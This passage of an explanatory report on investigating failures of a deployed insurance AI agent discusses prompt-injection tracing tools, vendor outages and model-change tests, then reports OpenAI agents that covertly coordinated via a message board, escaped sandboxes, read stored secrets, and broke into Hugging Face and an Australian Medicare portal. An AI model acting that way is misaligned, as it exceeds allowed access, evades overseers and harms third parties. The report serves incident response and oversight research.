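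In another test, which resembled a real investigation, the researchers mixed three planted reviews with seven genuine ones for each of 30 products. PromptLocate missed at most 4% of the planted reviews and wrongly flagged at most 1% of the genuine ones. A shop could use it to identify the accounts that posted the planted reviews.

PromptLocate doesn't need access to the model that the attacker manipulated, so it suits an insurer that rents its model. However, it needs a trained detector and performs poorly on long documents. When Wang and colleagues ran it on texts that averaged about 11,000 words, 93% of what it marked was harmless. They were promoting a rival method, but their explanation, that the detector had not been trained on long texts, is plausible. PromptLocate also looks for instructions, so it would not detect a changed number in a policy document.

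AttnTrace, Wang and colleagues' method, can find false facts as well as instructions. It starts from the bad output and looks for the passages that influenced it most. Language models calculate attention weights, which roughly indicate how much each token draws on every earlier one. AttnTrace splits the material into passages and scores each by the average weight of its five most influential tokens. If several planted passages support the same answer, they share the attention and each one looks less important. AttnTrace therefore repeats the calculation on 30 random selections, each with 40% of the passages, averages the scores, and lists the five highest-scoring passages.

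In tests with instructions planted in long documents, 96% to 99% of the passages the program listed were malicious. In tests with false texts in large document collections, 89% to 96% were. These figures are close to the best case, because the researchers had planted about as many passages as the program lists. When they planted only three, about two of the five listed passages were harmless, but removing all five almost always stopped the attack. For GPT-5, the success rate of planted instructions fell from 60% to zero.

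AttnTrace used a small open-weight model as a stand-in for GPT-5, because nobody outside OpenAI can read GPT-5's attention weights. The method worked about as well for GPT-5 as for open models. An investigator needs only the output and the material given to the model. In one demonstration, AttnTrace took 36 seconds to find a hidden instruction in an 18,350-word paper that had received a very positive AI review.

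The list shows which passages influenced the output, whether or not they were malicious. If the refund agent had correctly applied the insurer's rules, those rules would probably be at the top. Somebody still has to read the passages and judge whether they are malicious. AttnTrace also cannot trace an output to poisoned training data, a problem Wang and colleagues leave for future work.

### Finding how it got in

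Once investigators know which passage caused the harm, they still need to know how it entered the system, or the attacker can plant it again. Cai and colleagues built a tool called Origin to find the exact line of code that first brought the malicious content into the application.

One of their examples is GPT-Researcher, an open-source agent that writes research reports. A user complained that one report contained incorrect information, although the others were fine. The analyst considered three explanations: the model had made something up, somebody had altered the web pages it read, or somebody had poisoned its collection of documents. The analyst could rule out the first two from the log. But the log recorded steps such as planning and searching, not individual lines of code, and 1,518 places in the code could have let the poisoned content in. Checking them by hand would have taken hours.

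Origin needs the application's source code, and the developers must label the functions that read from or write to outside sources and internal stores. Origin then maps how data can flow through the code and groups the functions by the kind of work they do. The analyst uses the log to choose a suspicious activity, such as reading stored documents, and runs a query to check whether data from it could have reached the model and then the output. A second query narrows the result to a specific path. For memory poisoning, the analyst traces the harmful conversation and the earlier poisoning separately, then looks for the store they share.

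The researchers tested Origin on eight attacks against five open-source applications, and it found the correct entry point every time. In the GPT-Researcher case, it narrowed the 1,518 candidates to one. The result is promising, but the test was small and the tool's developers were reporting on their own use of it.

An insurer using Origin would run into several limits. If it bought its agent from a vendor, it may not have the source code Origin needs. Origin can also show that the content came from a stored document, but it can identify which one only if the application logged the file's name. If the name wasn't logged, Origin at least shows the developers where to add the log entry. Origin is also designed for applications whose code fixes the order of the steps. Many newer agents let the model choose what to do next, and Cai and colleagues leave those for future research.

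### Attack or ordinary error?

PromptLocate assumes that the text is contaminated, and the other two methods start from an output that somebody already suspects. Before using any of them, a responder has to consider whether manipulation caused the wrong refund.

Engineers can start with the letter as the model received it. If it contains a hidden instruction, they can test that passage as they would a stale document, by replaying the case with and without it. Finding a hidden instruction does not show that it caused the failure, because many are harmless. For example, an instruction for AI systems not to copy a web page would not explain a wrong refund, even if the agent read the page that day.

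False facts are harder to classify as mistakes or attacks. Suppose the refund rules in the database give customers 140 days to cancel instead of 14. A clerk's typing error and an act of sabotage would produce the same document and the same refunds, so no test of the model can distinguish them. The insurer has to find out who changed the document, whether that person normally edits it, and who benefited. The change may also have come from a supplier that attackers had breached.

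Comparing cases can also help reveal manipulation, because ordinary errors tend to hurt some customers and benefit others, whereas manipulation should usually benefit whoever supplied the text. This is only a clue, since an outdated document can also produce errors that all go in the same direction.

If the insurer mistakes an attack for an ordinary error, it may correct the one refund and tell the agent to be more careful. The planted text could remain in the agent's memory, and nobody would check whether it had affected other payments or exposed customers' data. An engineer who clears the memory or reloads the documents as a routine fix may destroy the only copy of the evidence.

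The insurer could also make the opposite mistake and treat an ordinary fault as an attack. It might then accuse an honest customer of fraud, or spend days looking for an intruder while the outdated rules keep producing wrong refunds. Saving the letter, the memory and the trace before anyone repairs anything makes both mistakes less likely.

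## Outages, unannounced changes and loss of access at AI vendors

Vendors, like attackers, can cause the refund agent to fail. The insurer rents its model, buys some of its software and keeps data on other companies' computers, so a problem at any of these vendors can affect the insurer's customers. Vendor disruptions fall into four kinds.

| Disruption | What the insurer sees | How it usually finds out |
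|---|---|---|
| Outage | Errors, long waits or failed logins | Its own monitors, within minutes |
| Changed behaviour under the same name | Normal replies that differ from last month's | A complaint, or a test designed to detect changes |
| Withdrawal of a model or of access | A notice with a deadline, or requests that stop working | A message from the vendor or a regulator |
| Breach at a supplier | Often nothing | The supplier's notice, or the news |

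These kinds of failure can overlap. A provider that withdraws a model may redirect requests for it to a newer one, so a customer who missed the notice gets different answers instead of an error.

### Outages

Ookla runs Downdetector, a website where people report problems with online services, and used its US reports to compare disruption at ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*, a summary of the results, gives six "high-signal disruption days" in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. A day counts when a service receives more than ten times its median number of daily reports. Claude had 39 of the 51 days, Gemini seven, Copilot three and ChatGPT two.

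The increase came from Claude and Gemini, which were both growing quickly. Gemini had no such days in the first quarter of 2025, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, so the other three services had all six. A year later, ChatGPT and Copilot had five between them. The figures therefore don't show that AI services in general became eight times less reliable.

Growth alone can add to a service's count of disruption days because, as NoCode.tech points out, Ookla takes each service's median over the full period of more than 15 months. Claude received almost no reports in early 2025 but about 3,500 a day in the first quarter of 2026. If its median over the whole period were 300, any day with more than ten times that, or 3,000 reports, would count, so a fairly ordinary day in 2026 might qualify. ChatGPT typically gets one or two thousand reports a day, so it needs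 well over 10,000 to qualify. The count is a reasonable sign that Claude had a rough quarter, but it is a poor way to rank the services.

People who report outages also can't tell whether the fault lies in the model, the login page, a cloud company or their own internet connection. A fault at Amazon's cloud service on 20 October 2025 led to more than 315,000 reports in the United States, and one at Microsoft's nine days later led to nearly 96,000. An insurer whose software calls a model directly will learn more from counting its own failed requests than from these reports.

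### Three services fail on one morning

On 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had outages. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three to fail at once.

Anthropic reported errors in several Claude models at 6.23 a.m. Pacific time, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. Grok failed within minutes of Claude. At about 7.43, a routing error at OpenAI stopped some people from reaching ChatGPT and the programming agent Codex. Claude recovered by 9.16 and Grok shortly after 10.

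Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated from the companies' incident records that the three outages overlapped for 93 minutes, from the start of OpenAI's routing error to the end of Claude's outage. But according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI applied a fix after 34 minutes and later recorded a second period of errors. ChatGPT may therefore have worked for part of the 93 minutes.

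SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, traced its outage to its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic may have been one of them, since ITPro reports that it had agreed in May to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre that SpaceX runs in Memphis. Anthropic blamed its own outage on an infrastructure problem, and no company publicly linked the three outages.

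The Memphis failure could explain why Claude and Grok failed at almost the same time, but it is harder to connect with ChatGPT's failure 80 minutes later. Some people suggested that users who had lost Claude and Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it, but OpenAI mentioned only the routing error. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud outages that day, and Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic, said its services were working normally. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether the outages overlapped by coincidence or because of a dependency that outsiders couldn't see.

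### What a second provider is worth

The missing explanation matters to any company that keeps a second provider as a backup, because the backup is useless while both are down. Suppose the insurer uses two providers that each work 99% of the time. A year has 8,760 hours, so each provider is down for about 88 of them. If they fail independently, the share of the year when both are down is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

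or about 53 minutes. Now suppose that a tenth of each provider's downtime has a common cause that stops both at once. This accounts for 0.001 of the year. The other 0.009 of each provider's downtime still overlaps by chance, so the total is

0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.001081

or about 9.5 hours a year.

| Share of each provider's downtime that has a common cause | Time per year with both down |
|---|---|
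| None | 53 minutes |
| 1% | 1.7 hours |
| 10% | 9.5 hours |
| 50% | 44 hours |
| All | 88 hours |

A backup that cuts 88 hours without service to 9.5 is still well worth having. But an insurer that assumed the providers' outages were independent would expect less than an hour without service and have more than ten times that. It would also need software that can switch between the providers, as Ticong points out, and these figures hold only if the switch is instant.

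Nobody outside the providers can estimate well how much of their outage risk is shared. On 3 September, Claude and ChatGPT had overlapping trouble for up to 93 minutes, more than the 53 minutes expected in a whole year if their outages were independent. This suggests that the outages aren't independent but doesn't prove it, because chance overlaps are also spread unevenly, and a company could go two years without one and then lose a whole morning.

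### How to test whether the model has changed

A changed model is harder to notice than an outage because it still returns the usual success code. On 29 January 2026, Together AI, which runs open-weight models for customers, redirected requests for one Mistral model to another with twice as many parameters. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) matched the switch to an entry in the company's public list of changes. A customer who hadn't read the list could have kept requesting the old model by name and receiving answers from the new one.

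Comparing one answer from before a suspected change with one from after it isn't enough to confirm that the change happened. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day, but the next day's version failed a test for safe encoding. The researchers suspected an unannounced change to the provider's infrastructure, but the model's ordinary randomness could also explain the failure.

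A customer can deal with the randomness by collecting many answers and comparing how often each one appears:

1. Choose a few prompts with short answers, and fix the settings.
2. Send each prompt many times while the service is working well, and count the answers. These counts are the reference.
3. Later, send the same prompts with the same settings and count again.
4. Use a two-sample test to calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one between the two sets of counts.

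Requests for a random choice work well as prompts, because models are bad at choosing randomly and each has its own favourites. Suppose the insurer asks its model to pick blue, green or red:

| | Blue | Green | Red | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 700 | 200 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Today | 20 | 18 | 12 | 50 |

The insurer first pools the two rows to estimate what an unchanged model would do. It would expect about 34 blue, 10 green and 5 red answers today. It then adds up the differences across all six cells:

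χ² = sum of (observed count − expected count)² / expected count ≈ 20.9

If the model had not changed, a value this large would occur in about three of every 100,000 tests (a p-value of about 0.00003), so the insurer can be fairly sure that something has changed.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, run this calculation on five prompts and combine the p-values:

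T = average of tan[π(½ − p)] over the prompts

combined p-value = ½ − arctan(T)/π

The formula gives a very small p-value far more weight than a moderate one. If one prompt has a p-value of 0.0001 and the other four have 0.5, the combined value is about 0.0005, so four uninformative prompts don't hide one clear result.

Miao and colleagues tested 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, and tried substituting each one for every other. Each check used 50 answers to each of the five prompts, or 250 requests. For the four models they examined most closely, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time. Checking one of these four cost between $0.003 and $0.048, and the reference, which took 5,000 requests, cost between $0.06 and $0.96.

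The test was designed for relays, resellers that pass customers' requests on to other companies' models and may secretly substitute a cheaper one. To detect a substitution, the insurer needs a reference from somewhere other than the relay, because if the relay served the wrong model from the first day, the insurer's old samples would match today's. *KBF* (2026) compares seven tests that work from a model's replies alone, and all of them need a trusted reference, such as the official service or a local copy of the model.

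An alarm also doesn't prove that the relay has switched models. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same but changed its settings or standing instructions, and the test still often raised an alarm. GPT-6 Sol failed every check after large changes, such as a new persona. The DeepSeek model failed at least 99% of checks after moderate ones, such as an instruction to answer in lower case. The insurer would probably want to know about such changes too, but it shouldn't accuse a vendor of fraud because of an alarm alone. A dishonest relay could pass the test by recognising its prompts and sending only those to the real model.

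### What continuous tests have found

A customer that tests every hour and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each time should expect about 438 false alarms a year. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, avoid this by adding up the evidence from successive tests and raising an alarm only when the total passes a threshold.

The system sends 800 short requests each time it runs and converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then measures how far the new answers are from the reference answers. To test whether that distance could be due to chance, it mixes the two sets, splits them at random many times and counts how often a random split gives a distance at least as large.

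In trials on their own server, the researchers changed the model, its version, the software that ran it, or the precision of its numbers. The system detected each change at the next hourly test, but it needed 18 tests to detect a small change in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6. In December 2025, it also flagged a change at Parasail, a company that hosts models. Parasail confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed.

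Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues use far fewer requests. They look for prompts where two possible first words are almost equally likely, as with "Queens" and "New York City" in the Feynman example. With the temperature at zero, even a tiny change to the model can make one of the two words disappear from the answers. Five such prompts, sent three times each, are enough for a check, and hourly checks would cost about $0.52 a year for each service. The researchers monitored 53 services daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. A provider's records directly confirmed only one of these changes, Together AI's switch of Mistral models.

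An even cheaper method uses the probabilities that some services report for each possible token. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to 189 services every hour for more than four months, at an estimated cost of $0.14 a year per service. They found 37 suspected changes, none among 19 OpenAI services. All but three involved open-weight models, which customers might expect to be especially stable. Only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a large relay, returned the probabilities the method needs.

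The 2025 results work out at about 0.9 suspected changes per service per year, and the 2026 results at about 2.4. The two studies covered different services and used different rules for what counts as a change, so the difference isn't evidence that changes have become more frequent. Both rates are high enough for a customer to expect some changes. Asking the vendor may not reveal what happened. When the researchers contacted four companies in 2025 about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and the other two declined to give details, although one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

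A detectable change can be harmless. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) compared two measures of change with scores on a difficult science exam and found little connection. But on long programming tasks, services that occasionally departed far from their normal behaviour did worse as the tasks went on, which suggests that agents are more at risk than systems that answer single questions. The insurer should therefore respond to an alarm by rerunning its test claims, for which it knows the right answers.

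### Losing a model, or the right to use it

When a provider retires a model, its customers have to move to another, and a replacement that is better on average can still be worse for a particular job. In the small manual trial in *Test Before You Deploy*, some newer Claude models changed the format of their output or added unrequested material. Software written for the old format might reject such answers.

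An average score can hide these problems, just as it can hide errors on Polish claims. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) therefore runs each test question 50 times on the old and new models and compares their success rates on each question.

A company can also lose the right to use a model that still works. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The two sides later fell out because the department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

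In letters dated 3 March 2026, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes this as the first such designation of an American company. Fortune (2026) reports that President Trump gave the military six months to stop using Claude, which was already part of many military systems.

Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal powers. A judge in San Francisco ruled against one designation in August. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority held that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national-security work. The majority therefore accepted the risk of a deliberate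 change by the vendor as a reason to remove its product. Anthropic disagreed with the ruling and was considering a further challenge.

The department's contractors were not involved in this dispute but still had to stop using Claude for some of their work. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that in February, before the designation, the department began asking large contractors whether and how they used Claude. Lockheed Martin confirmed that it had received such a request. The designation then required contractors to certify that they did not use Claude in their work for the department, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Pentagon formally designates Anthropic as supply-chain risk*.

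At first, the scope of the ban was unclear. Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*, a law firm's advice to contractors, warned that they would have to cut commercial ties with Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that contractors could still use Claude in unrelated projects, according to Reuters' *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). After the first court rulings in the spring, MeriTalk described the rule just as narrowly. Even under the narrow rule, contractors need records detailed enough to show which projects use Claude.

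### Products with somebody else's model inside

Public reports describe the department's questions and the required certificates, but not how any contractor carried out its search. The search is hard because a company can depend on a model it has never bought. The military itself used Claude partly through Palantir, a software company that partnered with Anthropic.

Suppose the insurer had to certify that none of its claims work used Claude. It could start by checking its invoices, including cloud bills, since Amazon also sells access to Claude. It could also search its network records for connections to Anthropic, which might reveal programs that engineers had set up without telling anyone, or staff who used Claude on personal accounts.

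Neither search would find a fraud check that the insurer bought from another vendor. The insurer sends each claim to the vendor, which sends it on to Claude, so the invoice and network records show only the vendor's name. The insurer has to ask the vendor, which may have to ask its own supplier. The answer can also go out of date if the vendor later changes models, and the insurer may not find out unless the contract requires notice.

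The tests for model change are not much help here. The fraud check may accept only claims and return only a score, so the insurer can't give it a test question such as asking it to pick a colour. Even if the insurer could, the vendor's own instructions to the model might change the answers so much that the insurer couldn't tell which model gave them.

Hidden dependence can also ruin a backup plan. The insurer might keep a second company's claims product ready in case Claude fails, without knowing that it also runs on Claude. The two products would then share nearly all the downtime that Claude causes. Even products built on different models can share a cloud region or a login service. To estimate the shared downtime, the insurer needs to know which models and data centres each vendor uses, as well as which vendors it relies on.

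### A breach at a supplier

In a breach, an intruder gets into a supplier's systems, or an employee misuses access to them, and steals data or tampers with the product. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which altered standing instructions reached people using Grok on the social network X. Two were blamed on rogue employees, including the May change that led to Grok's remarks about alleged white genocide, and the third was blamed on a bad update.

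The two incidents blamed on employees involved tampering, not theft of customer data. The May change was easy to notice because Grok's replies were so strange. An employee who wanted to stay unnoticed could have made a subtler change, such as instructing Grok to recommend one company's products slightly more often.

To a customer, tampering with a model looks like any other change that leaves the model's name unchanged, and the same tests may detect it. In experiments, Miao and colleagues found that new standing instructions often affect answers to unrelated questions. The tests would probably miss a change that takes effect only in response to a secret trigger.

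Stealing the insurer's claims by copying them from a vendor's computers doesn't change the model's answers, so no test of the model can reveal the theft. The insurer depends on the vendor to notice and report it. If a supplier to the fraud-check vendor held the stolen claims, the first warning will go to that vendor, and the insurer may not recognise the supplier's name when it appears in the news.

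## How warning signs are lost inside organisations

A supplier's warning is useful only if it reaches someone who understands it and can act on it. Warnings can also get lost within a single company, because the team that notices a problem may not be the one that understands it.

OpenAI has published an unusually detailed example. In July 2026, AI agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Some OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble in late May, but the company didn't connect its agents with the break-in until a week after it ended.

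### What OpenAI's staff saw, and when

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. OpenAI ran the test on isolated computers and turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could really do. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, traces the trouble to training runs in the spring.

| Date (2026) | What happened | What people at OpenAI knew |
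|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents in an internal store of software packages; others soon do the same | Apparently nothing |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission | An internal team sees some of this, and sees an agent using the notes as a message board |
| 27 June | A security tool detects suspicious network activity | Responders trace it to ExploitGym and the message board; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
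| 5 July | The package store is down after heavy agent activity | Responders open a security incident and find an administrator-level break-in |
| 7 July | Security tests resume | The leaders in charge of the response don't know what the message board means |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses a breach | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the breach affected its data |
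| 19 July | The security tool detects unusual use of internal accounts | Responders begin to stop ExploitGym but see no link with Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Responders find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI makes the link and tells Hugging Face |

People at OpenAI noticed warning signs on three occasions before the break-in, but nobody seems to have connected them. On 27 June, responders found agents using the package store as a message board. On 5 July, according to the same report, the message board's existence was still "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. The report does not explain why the information had not reached them after eight days, or what the team that saw similar activity in May did about it.

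It also does not give the on-call staff's reasons for letting the test continue. They may have thought they had found a harmless explanation. Security teams often set off their own alarms, and an alert from an authorised hacking test normally needs no further action.

The repairs of 5 and 6 July would have been a good response to an ordinary security hole. OpenAI took the package store offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the weakness the agents had used and reported it to the software's maker. Rebuilding the store also happened to erase the message board. But the repairs closed only one route to the internet and did not change the agents' tendency to look for others. When the tests resumed, agents regained internet access and started a new board within about a day.

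The alert on 19 July came at 12.03 UTC, and responders began to stop the tests at 17.37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the tool that had raised the alert.

OpenAI discovered its role in the Hugging Face breach almost by accident. Its monitoring had revealed an attack on OpenAI itself, but only Hugging Face's records revealed the attack on Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials OpenAI had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its records. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

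### How far to trust this history

Nearly everything known about what OpenAI's staff saw comes from OpenAI. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis of the incident. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. They received about 1,300 transcripts and could describe the agents' behaviour in detail, but the sighting in May, the alert on 27 June and the incident of 5 July all came before that period.

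OpenAI's account has also changed. Willison built his timeline from a talk the company gave on 5 August, and the timeline includes neither the May sighting nor the June alert. OpenAI included both in its technical report three weeks later, where it acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI wrote "should" instead. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical commentary, treats the difference as important. It is, because OpenAI admits a mistake only in the version with "should". OpenAI had reason to choose such words carefully. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company earlier that week, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

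The basic sequence is still fairly reliable, because it embarrasses the company that published it and the later dates fit Hugging Face's public announcement. The least reliable part is the explanation of why warnings went no further, since OpenAI says it is still reviewing that.

### OpenAI's explanation

According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (getting a model to do what its developers intend) as of security. Training had sometimes rewarded agents for reaching a goal by unintended means. In ExploitGym, they then faced tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could reason for longer were more likely to join in.

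This explains the behaviour, but not why OpenAI took so long to notice it. The company already had programs that read a model's written reasoning and flagged signs of misconduct. They monitored many of its main training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but not these tests.

After the incident, OpenAI tried out several of its checks on the tests or on records from them:

- In Codex, a second model can review risky actions before the agent takes them. In preliminary experiments, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI examined.
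- When agents had the harness and standing instructions of a real product, their tendency to attack infrastructure fell to less than 1% of its previous level.
- The current version of the program that reads reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

These results support the view that OpenAI had useful tools but failed to apply them widely enough. Its reason for switching off safeguards doesn't fully excuse this. A check that blocks dangerous actions would spoil a test of dangerous abilities, but a monitor that only watches and raises alerts need not affect the result.

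The third finding is less impressive because OpenAI tested the monitor on the same incident it had studied to improve the monitor's ability to recognise these behaviours. OpenAI also doesn't report how often its checks would have flagged harmless actions, which matters because permitted actions in a hacking test can look much like forbidden ones. Its product filters would have classed the agents' answers to ExploitGym as unsafe, but this is to be expected because the test asks for working attacks.

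An earlier alert might not have changed the outcome either. An alert on 27 June reached people who correctly traced its source and let the test continue. If the improved monitor had sent another on 9 or 10 July, somebody would still have had to decide that it was serious.

### Who has to justify stopping

OpenAI's remedies address both that decision and detection. It now requires reasoning monitors on all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The monitors alert security staff and researchers, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If responders can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they must pause the activity. OpenAI is also building software to end a test when nobody answers, and clarifying which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

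The 30-minute rule changes the default. Under the old arrangement, someone had to make a case for stopping, which is difficult when the evidence is unclear and the cost of stopping is obvious. Suppose that stopping a test wastes $50,000 of computing time, while letting a dangerous one continue would cost $10 million. Stopping is worthwhile whenever the probability of danger exceeds

50,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.5%

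An engineer who is 95% sure that an alert is harmless should therefore stop the test, though she would probably feel comfortable letting it run. If she stops it, she has to explain the lost $50,000 to her colleagues the next morning, whereas if she lets it run, another company may bear the $10 million loss.

The new rule might not have stopped the test on 27 June. The alert was genuine, but the rule applies only to the most severe alerts, so the result would have depended on how severely OpenAI rated agents leaving each other notes. The company is now defining such cases, including unauthorised coordination between agents.

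### The Medicare portal

Another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June, but the government didn't hear about it until September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. On 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, that the agent had read parts of program files and settings and had written a small test file. It found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also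 said that, at that stage, no personal information was believed to have been involved, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

| Stage | Dates | Time |
|---|---|---|
| From the break-in to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia | 12 August or earlier to 10 September | At least 29 days |
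| From the email to the moment security staff saw it | 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours |
| From the email to the prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The dates support this, since 83 days passed before OpenAI sent its email. The first part of the delay was a failure of detection. The second part came after OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident, so better monitoring would not have shortened it.

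Services Australia also lost time, though much less. OpenAI emailed an address where members of the public report security weaknesses, and staff checked that inbox once a day. They saw the message on a Friday afternoon and began to verify it on Monday. The email described a "security vulnerability", which was accurate but understated the problem. Such a report usually means that a weakness should be repaired before an intruder finds it, but one of OpenAI's own systems had already found this one and got in.

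Nothing in the published timeline suggests that Services Australia had noticed the break-in on its own. If a vendor is breached, a deployer's only warning could likewise be a message in an inbox that someone opens once a day. The deployer could at least give its vendors the address of someone who will recognise a serious message and know whom to call.

### What the old logs contained

OpenAI found the Medicare case by reviewing what it described as "billions" of agent test and training runs. Forlini (2026) reports in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that the company began publishing such incidents in September under a new disclosure framework. It also introduced a new process for staff to report safety issues internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

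By mid-October the list had 19 incidents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most dated from May or June and that OpenAI took months to discover or disclose them. The four newest entries all described events in June, and the company did not learn of three of them until August or September.

In one case, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had initially refused its request. In another, on 26 June, an agent spent cryptocurrency from a wallet that the testers had not given it. OpenAI discovered this in September. Both agents had questioned in their written reasoning whether the action was ethical or permitted, but went ahead.

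OpenAI's own records therefore already contained text that pointed to the problem. In the hospital case, another model had graded the agent's work, but it marked some of the responses correct and did not consistently flag the misconduct. Its job was to score the research task, and a grader that is not asked to look for unauthorised access can accept an answer that the agent got by breaking in.

The 19 cases cannot show how often agents misbehave, because OpenAI chose which ones to publish and is still examining far more. *AI: Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) cites an Axios report from late September that OpenAI and Anthropic were looking into tens of thousands of episodes. Some of those may turn out to be trivial.

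It is also too early to tell from the list whether detection has improved. OpenAI disclosed the most recent incident, which happened on 6 October, within ten days, much faster than three months. But the list dates from mid-October, so incidents from the same period that take longer to discover would not be on it yet.

### Why warnings go nowhere

OpenAI has more money and expertise for monitoring than almost any other organisation that deploys AI. But the organisational weaknesses behind its delays are common, and an insurer with no AI researchers could have all of them.

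A company may lack a complete inventory of its AI systems, or have one that omits useful details. OpenAI knew that ExploitGym existed, but it needed a list of every place where agents could use tools, with the monitors that ran on each. The entry for these tests would have shown a gap in monitoring. The insurer's register should also record who receives each system's alerts, because a claims assistant whose alerts go to a former employee is effectively unmonitored.

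Ownership is often unclear even when the system is on the register. The claims department uses the assistant, the IT department runs the harness, and the purchasing department signed the contract with the provider. When the assistant starts refusing valid claims, each department can reasonably assume the problem belongs to another. Unclear ownership may also be why some hospitals in the 2024 survey did not know whether they monitored their predictive AI.

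Security staff and the people who study a model's behaviour usually work in different teams, so each may see only part of an incident. At the insurer, a security analyst sees an approved account making a permitted refund, while the engineer responsible for the assistant sees one odd decision among thousands. Neither has enough reason to raise an alarm. A participant in Rao and colleagues' workshops asked, "Where do I report model behavior vs traditional security vulnerabilities?" and added that the answer was still unclear. OpenAI had a similar problem, and its new procedures list security, safety, alignment and training specialists as people who may have to respond together.

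Competition also discourages oversight. Workshop participants described a habit of moving fast even where mistakes have serious consequences, and said that vendors have little incentive to build monitoring features unless customers will pay for them. Too much procedure can also discourage oversight. One participant complained that compliance checks could delay a study of real users by months, by which time the product may have changed. OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July, two days after the outage. Its report doesn't explain the timing, but pressure to move fast could be a reason.

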